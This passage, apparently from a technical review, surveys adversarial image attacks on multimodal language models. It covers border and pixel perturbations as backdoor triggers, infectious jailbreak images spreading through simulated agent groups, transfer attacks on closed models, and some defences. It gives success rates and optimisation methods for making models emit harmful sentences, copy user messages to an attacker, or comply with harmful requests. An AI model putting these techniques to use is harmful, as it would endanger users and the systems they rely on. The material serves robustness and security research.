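| Border, 8 pixels | 87.0% | 92.0% | 95.0% | 72.5% | 96.5% | 88.5% |

The 6-pixel border succeeds more often than both pixel attacks in every column. On VQAv2 with 40 training pairs, it produced the threat for 179 of the 200 test questions, compared with 105 for the pixel attack at 32/255. With 80 pairs, its lead over the pixel attack at 48/255 shrinks to between 4 and 10 points. The 8-pixel border succeeds less often than the 48/255 pixel attack in two of the six columns.

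Using 40 pairs, Lu and colleagues raised ε further, up to 64/255, which lets every colour value move by up to a quarter of its full range, but the pixel attack still did worse than the 6-pixel border attack on all three image sets. Its best results at any ε were 77.0% on VQAv2, 79.5% on SVIT and 90.5% on the DALL-E 3 pictures.

Smaller differences in the table mean little because it has one figure per setting and no measure of how much the result would vary if someone recomputed the perturbation. That variation seems large. Adding 40 training pairs raised the success of the 32-pixel corners on VQAv2 from 3.0% to 50.5%, but lowered that of the 48-pixel corners on SVIT from 96.0% to 70.0%. The 6-pixel border's advantage is more credible because it appears on all three collections and with both training sizes.

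The high rates also depend on the trigger and the target. Across ten random trigger-target combinations, the 6-pixel border averaged 65.1% on VQAv2, 89.3% on SVIT and 90.6% on the DALL-E 3 pictures. When the target was a software command to delete an account, the border succeeded in 46.5% of cases on VQAv2 and never on the other two collections. Lu and colleagues attribute the complete failures to stopping the search after 500 steps. They tested these variations only with the border, so a pixel attack's success rate might have fallen by more or less.

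Moving from the 7-billion-weight version of LLaVA-1.5 to the 13-billion-weight version lowered the pixel attack's success rate on VQAv2 at 48/255 from 56.5% to 45.0%, while the 6-pixel border's rate stayed at 89.5%. On MiniGPT-4, another 2023 model, the border succeeded in only 43% of cases.

### The cost to normal answers

A perturbation that disrupts every answer would reveal the switch. Lu and colleagues therefore asked questions without the trigger and compared the replies with reference answers using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences two texts share.

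| Collection (40 pairs) | Pixel, ε = 32/255 | Border, 6 pixels | Border, 8 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 34.3 | 45.1 | 33.3 |
| SVIT | 32.6 | 41.4 | 41.4 |
| DALL-E 3 | 48.9 | 46.6 | 44.6 |

On both collections of photographs, the 6-pixel border produced the threat more often than the pixel attack and also preserved normal answers better. On the DALL-E 3 pictures, however, the pixel attack kept slightly more of the original wording.

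BLEU exaggerates the damage because it penalises correct answers that are worded differently. The 32-pixel corners on VQAv2 produced the threat in only 3% of cases but still scored just 60.1. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Its scores are higher, but they also favour the border on VQAv2, with 73.1 against 65.4.

### One picture among 256 agents

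Gu and colleagues tested a different threat, in which an adversarial image spreads by itself through a group of AI agents. They simulated 256 agents, all running LLaVA-1.5. Each had a name, a personality, a record of its last three exchanges and an album of ten pictures.

In every round, the software randomly pairs half of the agents, the questioners, with the other half, the answerers. Each questioner describes the kind of picture to discuss, and a CLIP-based search program finds the closest match in the questioner's album. The questioner then asks about that picture, and the answerer replies. The answerer also saves the picture in its own album, replacing the oldest one.

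The attacker puts one adversarial image into one agent's album and does nothing more. The image has to make the search program choose it, whatever the questioner wants to talk about, and make both agents say a fixed harmful sentence, despite their different personalities and chat histories. Gu and colleagues optimised the image for these goals at once, using 512 exchanges recorded in a separate simulation without an attack.

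An agent counts as infected when it outputs the exact harmful sentence. The current infection ratio is the share of agents infected in a given round, and the cumulative ratio is the share that have been infected at least once. The results below are averages over five harmful sentences, for agents instructed to have long and varied conversations. The paper reports results for the same settings twice, and the figures differ.

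| Attack | Cumulative, round 16 | Current, round 16 | Cumulative, second report | Current, second report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border, h = 6 | 88.98% | 81.48% | 85.62% | 78.12% |
| Border, h = 8 | 91.95% | 86.64% | 93.12% | 88.91% |
| Pixel, ε = 8/255 | 89.30% | 82.19% | 91.17% | 85.47% |
| Pixel, ε = 16/255 | 88.20% | 82.42% | 93.52% | 89.69% |

The pixel attack at 16/255 ranks last by cumulative ratio in the first set of results and first in the second. Its ratio changes by more than five points between the sets, while all the ratios in the first set fall within four points of each other. The ranking is therefore unreliable, and it is fairest to call the result a tie.

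With shorter and more uniform conversations, all four attacks had identical results, each infecting 240 of the 256 agents (93.75%) by round 16. One would expect this if every image worked nearly every time and the simulations used the same pairings, because the pairings alone would then determine how fast each image spread.

A simplified version of the paper's formula shows why strong attacks end up so close together. Let c be the share of agents that carry the image, and β the chance that a questioner who carries it selects it:

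cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + ½ × β × cₜ × (1 − cₜ)

The factor ½ reflects that only answerers can receive the image, and 1 − c is the chance that an answerer does not have it yet. The formula leaves out agents that later lose the image. Starting with one carrier among 256 agents, a perfect image (β = 1) reaches 83% of them after 16 rounds and 99.9% after 24. If questioners select the image only 80% of the time, it reaches 51% after 16 rounds and 98% after 24. A noticeably weaker image therefore looks almost perfect by round 24, when all four attacks in the table had cumulative ratios of at least 99.5%.

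### Failures at smaller budgets

The attacks would be easier to compare at budgets where they sometimes fail. Gu and colleagues report several failures in varied conversations when h was below 6 or ε was below 8/255, but they give no success rates for these budgets. All three failures they analyse involved borders 4 pixels wide.

In one of the three cases, the infection spread very slowly. In another, the infection ratio rose and then suddenly dropped, and in the third it stayed low throughout. The image continued to spread in all three cases because the search program kept selecting it, but the agents stopped producing the exact sentence. Gu and colleagues suspect that the agents' conversations had drifted too far from those used to compute the image.

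Many of the failed replies were still harmful. One agent replaced part of an insult with a different insult, and another repeated the whole target sentence but added a question about the colour of the sky. The replies in the three failed cases had average BLEU scores of 0.83, 0.58 and 0.63, where 1 means identical to the target. The minimum budget of 6 pixels or 8/255 therefore applies to an attacker who needs exact wording, such as a working software command, and a smaller budget could be enough for someone who only wants abusive text.

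### The same simulation in 2026

Ma, Yang and Zhang repeated the simulation with a wider range of budgets in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (May 2026). They were testing a defence but also ran the attack without one. Their system had 128 agents, four of which started with the adversarial image. LLaVA-1.5 was again the main model.

| Border attack | Infected by round 8 | Pixel attack | Infected by round 8 |
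|---|---|---|---|
| h = 6 | 63.28% | ε = 4/255 | 57.81% |
| h = 8 | 64.84% | ε = 8/255 | 61.71% |
| h = 10 | 57.81% | ε = 16/255 | 60.94% |
| h = 12 | 57.81% | ε = 32/255 | 63.28% |

Neither attack clearly succeeds more often, and a budget eight times as large barely helps the pixel attack. The highest and lowest cumulative infection ratios differ by only nine of the 128 agents, and every attack had infected all the agents by round 24.

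However, the rows for h = 10, h = 12 and ε = 4/255 have the same cumulative ratios at rounds 8 and 24, and the same current ratios at rounds 8, 16 and 24, which makes the results less trustworthy. The matches might not be an error, because three images that always work would give the same counts if the simulations used the same pairings.

That explanation fits less well elsewhere. A table on the diversity of the agents' conversations has identical figures for h = 6 and h = 12, although the two runs had different infection rates. Another table, which compares models at ε = 16/255, has identical rows for InternVL2 and InstructBLIP, with a current ratio of 91.41% at round 16 and 87.50% at round 24. These attacks did not always succeed, so two different models would have had to fail equally often at both rounds. A copying error seems more likely.

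The result at 4/255 appears to contradict the failures that Gu and colleagues saw below 8/255, but it deserves particular caution because it comes from one of the three matching rows. The results for Qwen2-VL, a 2024 model, have no such duplicate. At 16/255, the pixel attack had infected every Qwen2-VL agent at least once by round 24, and 87.5% of them produced the harmful sentence in that round. Ma and colleagues did not test a border on the newer models.

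### Success by budget on a single picture

Bailey and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of how success depends on the budget when the attacker prepares one picture for many possible prompts. They attacked a 2023 version of LLaVA built on the language model LLaMA-2-13B. They compared pixel attacks with square patches of unrestricted colour, placed either in a fixed position or in a random position each time, but did not test borders.

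The attacks had three goals, each with its own column of results. The first was to make the model output a fixed sentence, the second was to make it copy the user's message into a command that would e-mail the message to the attacker, and the third was to make it comply with harmful requests.

| Budget | Fixed sentence | Copy the user's message | Comply with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered picture | 0% | 0% | 4% |
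| ε = 1/255 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| ε = 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| ε = 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% |
| ε = 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% |
| ε = 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% |
| ε = 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| Fixed patch, 40 pixels | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Fixed patch, 60 pixels | 95% | 4% | not tested |
| Fixed patch, 80 pixels | 100% | 79% | not tested |
| Fixed patch, 100 pixels | 100% | 92% | not tested |
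| Moving patch, 120 pixels | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Moving patch, 160 pixels | 98% | 0% | not tested |
| Moving patch, 200 pixels | 99% | 36% | not tested |

For a fixed sentence, success jumps from 0% at 2/255 to 94% at 4/255. It jumps similarly between fixed patches of 40 and 60 pixels, which cover about 3% and 7% of the picture. Two attacks can therefore seem equally effective because both budgets are well above the level where success jumps, or because both are below it.

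The patch size that matches a given ε also depends on the goal. For the fixed sentence, a patch 60 pixels wide does about as well as ε = 4/255. For copying the user's message, the patch has to be 80 pixels wide to match the reliability of 4/255, which is nearly twice the area. A 60-pixel patch almost always fails at this, probably because the reply has to include text that the attacker could not know in advance.

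Some goals need far more than 4/255. Bailey and colleagues tested their Eiffel Tower images with 20 questions whose answers depend on whether the tower stands in Paris or Rome. At 8/255, the model gave answers consistent with Rome for only 5% of them, although images at that budget could almost always make it recite a sentence. The share rose to 10% at 16/255, 40% at 32/255, 70% at 64/255 and 85% with no limit on the perturbation. A written instruction achieved 100%.

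### Why the border wins in one experiment and ties in the other

Pixel attacks on LLaVA-1.5 produced seemingly contradictory results. The backdoor attack succeeded in about half of the VQAv2 cases at a budget of 32/255, while the attack on agents infected nearly all of them at 8/255.

A more lenient measure could produce such a gap, but it does not explain this one. The cumulative ratio gives an agent several chances to produce the harmful sentence. If an image worked 52.5% of the time and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in three attempts would be 1 − 0.475³, or about 89%, which is almost exactly what Gu and colleagues report for the pixel attack at round 16. However, the current ratio allows only one attempt per round, and by round 24 of the varied conversations it was still 97.97% at ε = 8/255 and 98.75% at ε = 16/255.

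The border attack won in the hidden-switch experiment even though the pixel attack had the larger budget, so budget size doesn't explain the result either. In the linear toy model, a 6-pixel border is about as strong as a pixel attack at 8/255 and much weaker than one at 32/255.

The best explanation is that the hidden switch had to work on pictures the attacker had never seen. In the agent simulation, the conversations vary but the picture stays the same, so the attacker can adjust every colour value to suit it, and a small budget is enough. The results of Bailey and colleagues fit this explanation, since 4/255 was usually enough for a fixed sentence when the picture did not change.

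A universal pixel perturbation is added to a different photograph each time, so a change that helps the attack on one photograph can hurt it on another. With a border attack, the border stays the same and only the picture inside it varies.

If this is right, the pixel attack should benefit more than the border attack from a larger collection of training pictures. Going from 40 to 80 pairs improved the pixel attack in five of six comparisons, by 6 points on average. The border attack improved in only two of six and lost 4.5 points on average. The corner attack, which also overwrites part of the picture, should share the border attack's advantage. With 40 pairs, the 48-pixel corners beat the pixel attack at 48/255 on all three collections, but with 80 pairs they did so on only one. These results moderately support the explanation, given how much they vary between runs.

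The two experiments also differ in how thoroughly they searched. Lu and colleagues ran 500 steps and used the final perturbation. Gu and colleagues ran 12,800 steps, regularly tested the image on held-out conversations, and kept the best version. The gap in computation is smaller than the gap in steps, because each of the 500 steps used 20 altered copies of the input. Still, a longer search might have helped the pixel attack more than the border attack, which already succeeded about 90% of the time. Nobody has run the two attacks on changing pictures with the longer search, so the difference in search remains the most serious alternative explanation.

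The backdoor also had to stay inactive when the trigger was absent, which the agent simulation did not require. This makes the task harder for both attacks, but there is little sign that the pixel attack succeeded less often because it preserved normal answers better. On the photographs, it did worse than the 6-pixel border on both attack success and normal answers.

In the agent simulation, both attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time, but both had more than enough budget for the task. This tie doesn't show that they are equally strong, because one might fail sooner as the budget shrinks, and the published results include no success rates at smaller budgets.

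Which result matters also depends on how visible the perturbation is allowed to be. Human observers in tests often noticed perturbations at 8/255 and 16/255. The hidden-switch experiment started at 32/255, so it compares a visible border with a pixel attack that is probably visible too. An attacker who needs a universal perturbation and can accept a visible one has good reason to choose the border. For a single prepared picture, a pixel attack at 8/255 works about as well as a 6-pixel border and leaves no obvious strip. The experiment did not test universal pixel perturbations at 8/255 or 16/255, but the rates at 32/255 suggest that they would often fail.

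### Why a larger budget does not always help

Measured success often falls as the budget grows, even though in principle a larger budget can never make the best possible attack worse. Every image allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, and an attacker with an 8-pixel border can leave the inner 2 pixels unchanged. The table shows the results of Lu and colleagues with 40 training pairs.

| Attack and collection | Smallest budget | Second | Third | Fourth | Largest budget |
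|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel, VQAv2 | 52.5% | 61.0% | 56.5% | 75.5% | 77.0% |
| Pixel, SVIT | 61.5% | 74.0% | 77.5% | 79.5% | 59.5% |
| Pixel, DALL-E 3 | 72.5% | 78.5% | 90.5% | 72.0% | 84.5% |
| Border, VQAv2 | 89.5% | 90.5% | 87.0% | 94.0% | 89.5% |
| Border, SVIT | 95.0% | 95.5% | 95.0% | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| Border, DALL-E 3 | 95.5% | 87.0% | 96.5% | 87.0% | 89.0% |

The pixel attack's ε rises from 32/255 to 64/255 in steps of 8/255, and the border's width rises from 6 to 10 pixels in steps of 1. The pixel attack improves in nine of the twelve steps between neighbouring budgets. The border attack improves in six and gets worse in six, as one would expect if a 6-pixel border were already wide enough and the changes between widths were due to chance.

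One source of chance is the search, which may not find the best image the budget allows. When Gu and colleagues compared search methods, they also measured the cumulative ratio at round 16 after different numbers of passes through the training conversations. With PGD, it was 78% after 50 passes but only 25% after 100. With momentum added, it fell less, from 86% to 67%. The budget was the same throughout, yet these differences are larger than most of those between neighbouring budgets in the table. These swings especially affect experiments that always use the last perturbation, as Lu and colleagues did.

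A larger budget also makes it easier for the perturbation to overfit, relying on details of the training pictures and questions and working less well on new ones. More training pairs should reduce this problem, but the evidence is mixed. With 40 pairs, widening the border from 6 to 8 pixels changed success by at most 2.5 points on any collection. With 80 pairs, it raised success by 3.5 points on VQAv2 but lowered it by 17.5 on SVIT and 11.5 on the DALL-E 3 pictures. Overfitting would have caused larger drops with 40 pairs than with 80, so uneven searches are the more likely cause.

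In other cases, the attack satisfies its loss without achieving what the attacker wants. Bailey and colleagues trained images to make LLaVA begin its reply to a harmful request with an agreement such as "Sure, here is how", expecting the model to continue with the help requested. At 8/255 and 16/255, LLaVA made a reasonable attempt to help in 92% of its replies. With no limit on the perturbation, the figure fell to 64% because the model would recite the opening, which was all the loss rewarded, and then stop.

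An attacker who does not know how the model will be questioned faces a similar problem. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) attacked judges, which are multimodal models that score pictures for quality or safety. The attacker wants a higher score but does not control the judge's questions or scoring method. Some judges base the score on the probability of answering "Yes" to one question. Others combine the answers to many small questions or write out a numerical rating.

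Attacks adapted from earlier work raised the scores of all three kinds of judge, but often by a limited amount. Wang, Pang and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's lack of control and to the mismatch between what the attacks optimise and how the judges score. Raising ε alone would not fix that mismatch. Wang, Pang and colleagues got better results with a new loss, which optimises the picture to get a "Yes" to simple questions about its content and to produce internal vectors like those of pictures that genuinely score well.

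## Do these images work on models the attacker cannot inspect?

Some of these images work on closed models. An attacker can compute a pixel attack on open models and then send the image to a closed one. In 2026, researchers used this method to make models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI describe things that were not in the picture. Making an unfamiliar model comply with harmful requests is much harder. A study of more than 40 open models found that images made to do this on one model almost never worked on another.

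An adversarial image transfers when it works on a model that the attacker did not use to compute it. To attack a closed model, the attacker computes the image on open models, called surrogates. The attacker needs the surrogates' weights, but only needs to be able to send an image to the closed model.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples from the browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three described an altered photograph of a panda as a dog, and an altered photograph of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. These examples are selected successes, so they don't show how often the attack works.

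### Why an image can fool a model it was not made for

Image encoders trained on similar pictures learn to respond to similar patterns, so a faint pattern that one encoder processes as fur may have the same effect on another. But a perturbation also exploits accidental details of the surrogate, which differ from model to model.

The linear toy model from the section on pixel attacks illustrates both effects. Suppose each model's weights match a common pattern of positive and negative signs on a random 70% of the colour values. Any two models then agree on 58% of the values. A perturbation at ε = 8/255 shifts the surrogate's score by 47. On the closed model, 58% of the changes push the score in the intended direction and the other 42% push it back, so only 16% of the effect remains, a shift of about 7.6. The attack fails against a model that is 99.99% sure of "dog", because changing its answer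 takes a shift of 9.2.

If the attacker averages the weights of five surrogates, their accidental details partly cancel, and the average matches the common pattern on 84% of the values. The shift on the closed model rises to 12.7, which is enough for the attack to succeed. Each additional surrogate helps less, and the shift cannot exceed 18.9 because the closed model has its own accidental details. Doubling ε would double all these shifts, which may explain why transfer attacks often use 16/255 when a white-box attack can succeed with 4/255.

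Averaging should matter less when the models are nearly alike. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained ten small classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Pixel attacks on one or more of them worked almost as well on the others, and using more surrogates made no clear difference.

### Matching a picture instead of a sentence

M-Attack-V2, the attack of Zhao and colleagues, does not need to run a language model at all. The attacker picks a target picture, such as one of a dog, and perturbs the photograph until the surrogates' image encoders give it a vector similar to the dog's. In simplified form, with fₘ for the surrogate encoders and Tₖ for random crops of the photograph, the attacker tries to:

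maximise the average over m and k of cos( fₘ(Tₖ(x + δ)), fₘ(target) ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the closed model's encoder responds to the image as the surrogates do, its language model receives dog-like features, whatever the user asks. The attacker therefore needs neither the closed model's weights nor the user's question. However, as in the token-matching attack of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker cannot dictate the wording of the answer.

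Each crop is a random part of the photograph, enlarged to the size the encoder expects. Cropping moves the picture relative to the encoder's grid of squares, so a perturbation that relies on one exact position stops working on the next crop. Averaging over crops favours patterns that work at many positions and sizes, which helps because the attacker does not know how the closed model resizes or divides an image.

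Crops also make the search noisier. Zhao and colleagues found that the gradients for two crops had a cosine similarity below 0.1 once the crops overlapped by less than 80%. The earlier M-Attack used a single crop per step, so successive steps pointed in almost unrelated directions. M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of K crops at each step. If the gradients have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is at most:

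σ²/K + (K − 1)/K × ρσ²

With ρ = 0.1, ten crops reduce the variance to 19% of its original value, but a hundred crops reduce it only to 11%. M-Attack-V2 also aims at several pictures similar to the target, so the search doesn't depend too much on the details of one picture.

The choice of surrogates seems to matter more than any of this. In tests on Claude 3.7, two surrogates that divide the image into squares 32 pixels wide gave a success rate of 70%, while two that use 14-pixel squares gave 6%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the 14-pixel pair did better, with 92% against 59%. Removing the crop averaging from the full attack lowered success by only 1 point on Claude 3.7 and 5 points on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mixing surrogates with different square sizes reduces the risk of choosing the wrong size. Adding two encoders of other kinds to a set of four CLIP models raised success on three GPT-6 models by 7 to 14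 points.

### M-Attack-V2 on closed models

Zhao and colleagues paired 100 photographs with 100 unrelated target pictures and set ε to 16/255. They asked each closed model to describe the adversarial image, and an AI judge scored how closely the description matched the target picture, from 0 to 1. They counted the attack as a success if the score reached 0.3.

The February 2026 version of the paper reports that switching from M-Attack to M-Attack-V2 raised the success rate from 98% to 100% on GPT-5, from 83% to 97% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 8% to 30% on Claude 4.0. A later version covers newer models and repeats most of the tests with 1,000 pairs.

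| Model | M-Attack, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 100 pairs | M-Attack, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 28% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 32% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 87% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 72% | 88% |

The figures for 1,000 pairs are more reliable than those for 100 pairs, because the paper reports some of the 100-pair results more than once with different values. For example, the success rate of M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Luna at 16/255 is 76% in one table and 58% in another. M-Attack-V2 beats its predecessor on every model in both sets of columns, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact rates.

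Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. Success on OpenAI's models fell from 100% on GPT-5 to about 60% on GPT-6 Astra, but success on Anthropic's rose from 30% on Claude 4.0 to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The two versions used different judges, so small differences mean little, but a different judge is unlikely to explain a rise of 67 points. One possible cause is that Anthropic switched to an image encoder more like the surrogates, but outsiders cannot check this because the companies do not disclose these details.

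Extra reasoning did not protect the models much either. GPT-5 failed on 96% to 100% of the images at low, medium and high reasoning effort. OpenAI's o3 sometimes flagged part of an image as suspicious and zoomed in on it, but still gave a final answer close to a description of the target picture.

The budget made a large difference. The table gives M-Attack-V2's success rate from a separate set of runs with 100 pairs.

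| Model | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 58% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% |

At 4/255, a white-box attack could already make LLaVA output a fixed sentence, but M-Attack-V2 usually failed to make four of these five models give even a wrong description. Transfer attacks therefore need larger budgets, and at those budgets volunteers noticed many of M-Attack-V2's perturbations.

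Later papers report higher success rates for other attacks. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% across three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, with a higher rate than M-Attack-V2 on all five. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports a higher success rate on Claude 4.7 (76.5%) than on the older Claude 4.6 (69.2%).

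### How close the wrong description has to be

A threshold of 0.3 is lenient, so an attack can pass even if the model doesn't describe the target picture accurately. If the target picture shows a brown dog catching a frisbee in a park, a judge might accept "a dog outdoors". Still, chance alone rarely produces a success, since the weakest attacks in the comparison scored between 0% and 5% on most closed models.

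Zhao and colleagues also checked descriptions against a short list of keywords for each target picture, such as its main subject, action and setting. With 1,000 pairs, M-Attack-V2 got every keyword into 17% to 18% of the descriptions by the three GPT-6 models, 39% of those by Gemini 3.8 Flash and 51% of those by Grok 4.7.

*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) raises the threshold on the judge's score to 0.9. At that threshold, its attack succeeds on only 3.3% to 15% of images, depending on the closed model. M-Attack-V2 does worse on the models where both results are legible, succeeding on 2.1% of images for GPT-5.4, 8.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on. Requiring an exact sentence is even stricter, because many different wordings can closely describe the same picture.

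An attack can do damage without controlling the model's exact words. Zhao and colleagues perturbed chest X-rays so that models would describe unrelated everyday pictures, and succeeded on 83% of the X-rays with Claude 3.7 and 97% with GPT-4o. A wrong subject is enough to cause a mistake in a program that sorts or files images. But an attacker who wants a software agent to open a particular web address needs exact control, which none of these results on closed models demonstrates.

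### Jailbreak images that failed to transfer

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with harmful requests. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tried to make jailbreak images that work on models other than those used to make them. They used more than 40 models, all of them open. The models differed in their image encoders, language models and training data, so the researchers could test what transfer depends on.

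The attack computed each image by raising the probability that a model would give helpful answers to a set of harmful requests. Each colour value could take any of its 256 levels, so the attack had a far larger budget than M-Attack-V2. Computing an image usually took fewer than 500 steps, and the image always worked on the model used to compute it, including for requests outside the set. It had almost no effect on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or language model.

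Averaging over surrogate models did not make the images transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues computed images on three groups of eight models. Each image worked on all eight models in its group and on none outside it. Jailbreaking eight models at once took about as many steps as jailbreaking one. This suggests that an image can vary in so many ways that the search can jailbreak all eight models without finding a weakness they share. The toy model cannot show this because its models have only one direction to exploit.

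The exceptions involved nearly identical models. Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models that started from the same weights and were trained on overlapping data. An image computed on one of them raised the score for harmful and helpful answers on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was computed on. An image computed on a model after one pass through its training data had little effect on the same model after three passes. An image worked almost perfectly on another model only when it was computed on a group of eight near-copies of that model.

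Results from one pair of models suggest that transfer depends on the adapter between the image encoder and the language model. The two models started from identical weights, but one had an extra training stage that changed only the adapter. Images did not transfer between them at all, even when they were made on a group of eight similar models.

Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that transferable jailbreaks are impossible. They also examined an earlier report of success by Niu and colleagues, which counted any reply as a success unless it began with a standard refusal phrase. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave LLaVA one of the report's example prompts without any image, the model produced almost the same harmful answer, so the example is not evidence that the image had an effect.

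### Why wrong descriptions transfer and jailbreaks do not

Gupta and colleagues, including Schaeffer, studied the adapter further by comparing how several open models represent the same 100 small photographs. Just after the adapter, no two models had similar vectors. By the last layer of the language model, the vectors were similar again in models built on the same language model.

One explanation for the failure treats an image as a disturbance to the language model's internal vectors. Suppose two models compute exactly the same function, but the internal vectors of one are a randomly rotated copy of the other's. Any change to the input affects both models equally, but a change made directly to the first model's internal vectors points in a random direction when applied to the second's. If the vectors have H dimensions, the share of the effect that remains has an average size of about √(2/(πH)),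 or 1.2% for H = 4,096, and is as likely to hurt the attack as to help it.

To test whether the adapter blocks transfer, Gupta and colleagues skipped the encoder and the adapter and optimised the vectors that enter the language model. These attacks did transfer to other models, which supports the idea. However, the method doesn't produce an image that an attacker could upload, and there may be no image that produces those vectors.

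This explanation is incomplete. It implies that a pixel perturbation, as a change to the input, should transfer between models that respond to pictures in the same way. M-Attack-V2's images also pass through an adapter, and they do transfer. The two attacks probably transfer differently because they need different responses from the closed model. Every useful multimodal model has to turn dog-like features into the word "dog", however its adapter represents them, but nothing in training requires two models to comply with harmful requests in response to the same odd pattern. Matching a real picture also removes much of the freedom that let the jailbreak search fit each model separately.

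Adapters cannot fully explain the failure to transfer either. In 2024, Rando and colleagues independently found that image jailbreaks also failed to transfer between Chameleon models, which process images and text together from the start. Gupta and colleagues did not test such models, but suspect that these models also represent images differently from one another.

### A perturbation confined to an X

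The successful attacks on closed models described so far can change every pixel. *XSPA* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2026) changes only the pixels on two thin lines that form an X. On a 224×224 image, the X covers about 1.76% of the pixels, or roughly 880, which is almost the same as the 892 in a one-pixel-wide border.

Hu and colleagues computed the perturbation on a CLIP-type encoder. They used a mask like the one in border attacks, but also limited how far each colour value could change. The loss pushed the image's vector away from descriptions of the true content and towards false ones. They tested 300 photographs on four encoders, each choosing among 80 categories. The largest drop in accuracy was from 97% to 30%, and the smallest was from 98% to 61%.

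The same kind of image also disrupted six open multimodal models. GPT-4 scored how well their captions matched the photographs, and the average score fell from 78.6% to 46.4% on LLaVA-1.5, from 72.1% to 44.2% on LLaVA-1.6 and from 70.2% to 11.6% on OpenFlamingo. The two LLaVA models use the same image encoder and lost similar amounts, 32 and 28 points, as one would expect if the damage happens mainly in the encoder. A weakness in one popular encoder can therefore affect every model built on it.

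It is unclear how much of this is transfer, because Hu and colleagues do not say which encoder they used to attack which model. If they used LLaVA's own encoder to attack LLaVA, the attacker already had the part of the model that matters most. The test included no closed models. The score fell whenever a caption strayed from the photograph, and causing that is easier than making a model describe a chosen target. GPT-4o rated the altered images clearly less natural than the originals, at 2.7 to 2.9 on a four-point scale compared with 3.65, although the paper's title describes the changes as imperceptible.

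### Would a border transfer?

The experiments described here test closed models only with pixel attacks, not border attacks. The X-shaped perturbation shows that changing a confined area can disrupt several open models, but it runs through the middle of the picture, where the subject usually is.

A border probably transfers worse than a pixel attack because it leaves the subject intact. A closed model can still recognise the panda, and the border has to outweigh it. Zhao and colleagues found that the best surrogates concentrated their attention on the main object, which suggests that changes there transfer best. CrossMPI also did slightly better on unfamiliar models by moving more of its budget towards the main object.

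Averaging over crops would also work poorly, because a crop from the middle of the picture contains no border and gives the attacker no gradient. Yet a border may need this protection more than a pixel attack does. A shift of up to two pixels made a frame by Bissenali and colleagues nearly ineffective, even on the model they had attacked. A closed model that resizes the image or divides it differently could also make a border ineffective.

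The main argument for the border attack is that it may change the border's colours without limit. In the toy model, a 6-pixel border computed on one surrogate shifts the closed model's score by about 12.5, compared with 7.6 for a pixel attack at 8/255, so the border would succeed where the pixel attack fails. Strong colours could also form shapes that any encoder recognises, as they did in the large patches of Bailey and colleagues, but a 6-pixel strip has little room for an object.

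The attack's goal probably matters more than where it changes the image. A border trained to resemble a target picture on several encoders would have a better chance than one trained to force an exact sentence on one model, which faces the same obstacle as the jailbreak images however strong its colours. Researchers could compare the first kind of border directly with M-Attack-V2 by using the same surrogates and picture pairs.

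## What stops each attack, and does a defence against one stop the other?

Cropping the edges of an image removes a border attack completely if the crop is wide enough, but it can leave a pixel attack almost intact. Training a model to resist small changes across the whole image helps against pixel attacks but may not help against large changes at the edge. In tests on groups of AI agents, two defences that respond to an image's effects worked against both kinds of attack.

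### Resizing, compression and noise

Websites and chatbots often resize or recompress the images they receive, which can damage a perturbation by accident. Thin borders are damaged most. When Żołna and colleagues scaled framed photographs back to their original size, the classifier recovered much of its accuracy with a 1-pixel frame but almost none with a 4-pixel frame. Accuracy rose from 0.44% to 20% with a 2-pixel frame and from 0.11% to 5.32% with a 3-pixel frame.

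An attacker who expects rescaling and knows the model's input size can shrink the photograph before adding the frame, so the frame is not rescaled. Frames trained for this setup reduced accuracy to 33.87% at width 1 and 1.09% at width 2, compared with 56% and 20% when the frame was rescaled.

Lu and colleagues tested how well their 6-pixel trigger-word border survives processing. The table gives the share of questions containing the trigger word that still produced the threat.

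| Collection | No processing | Cropping and resizing | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 89.5% | 90.5% | 74.0% |
| SVIT | 95.0% | 90.5% | 85.5% |
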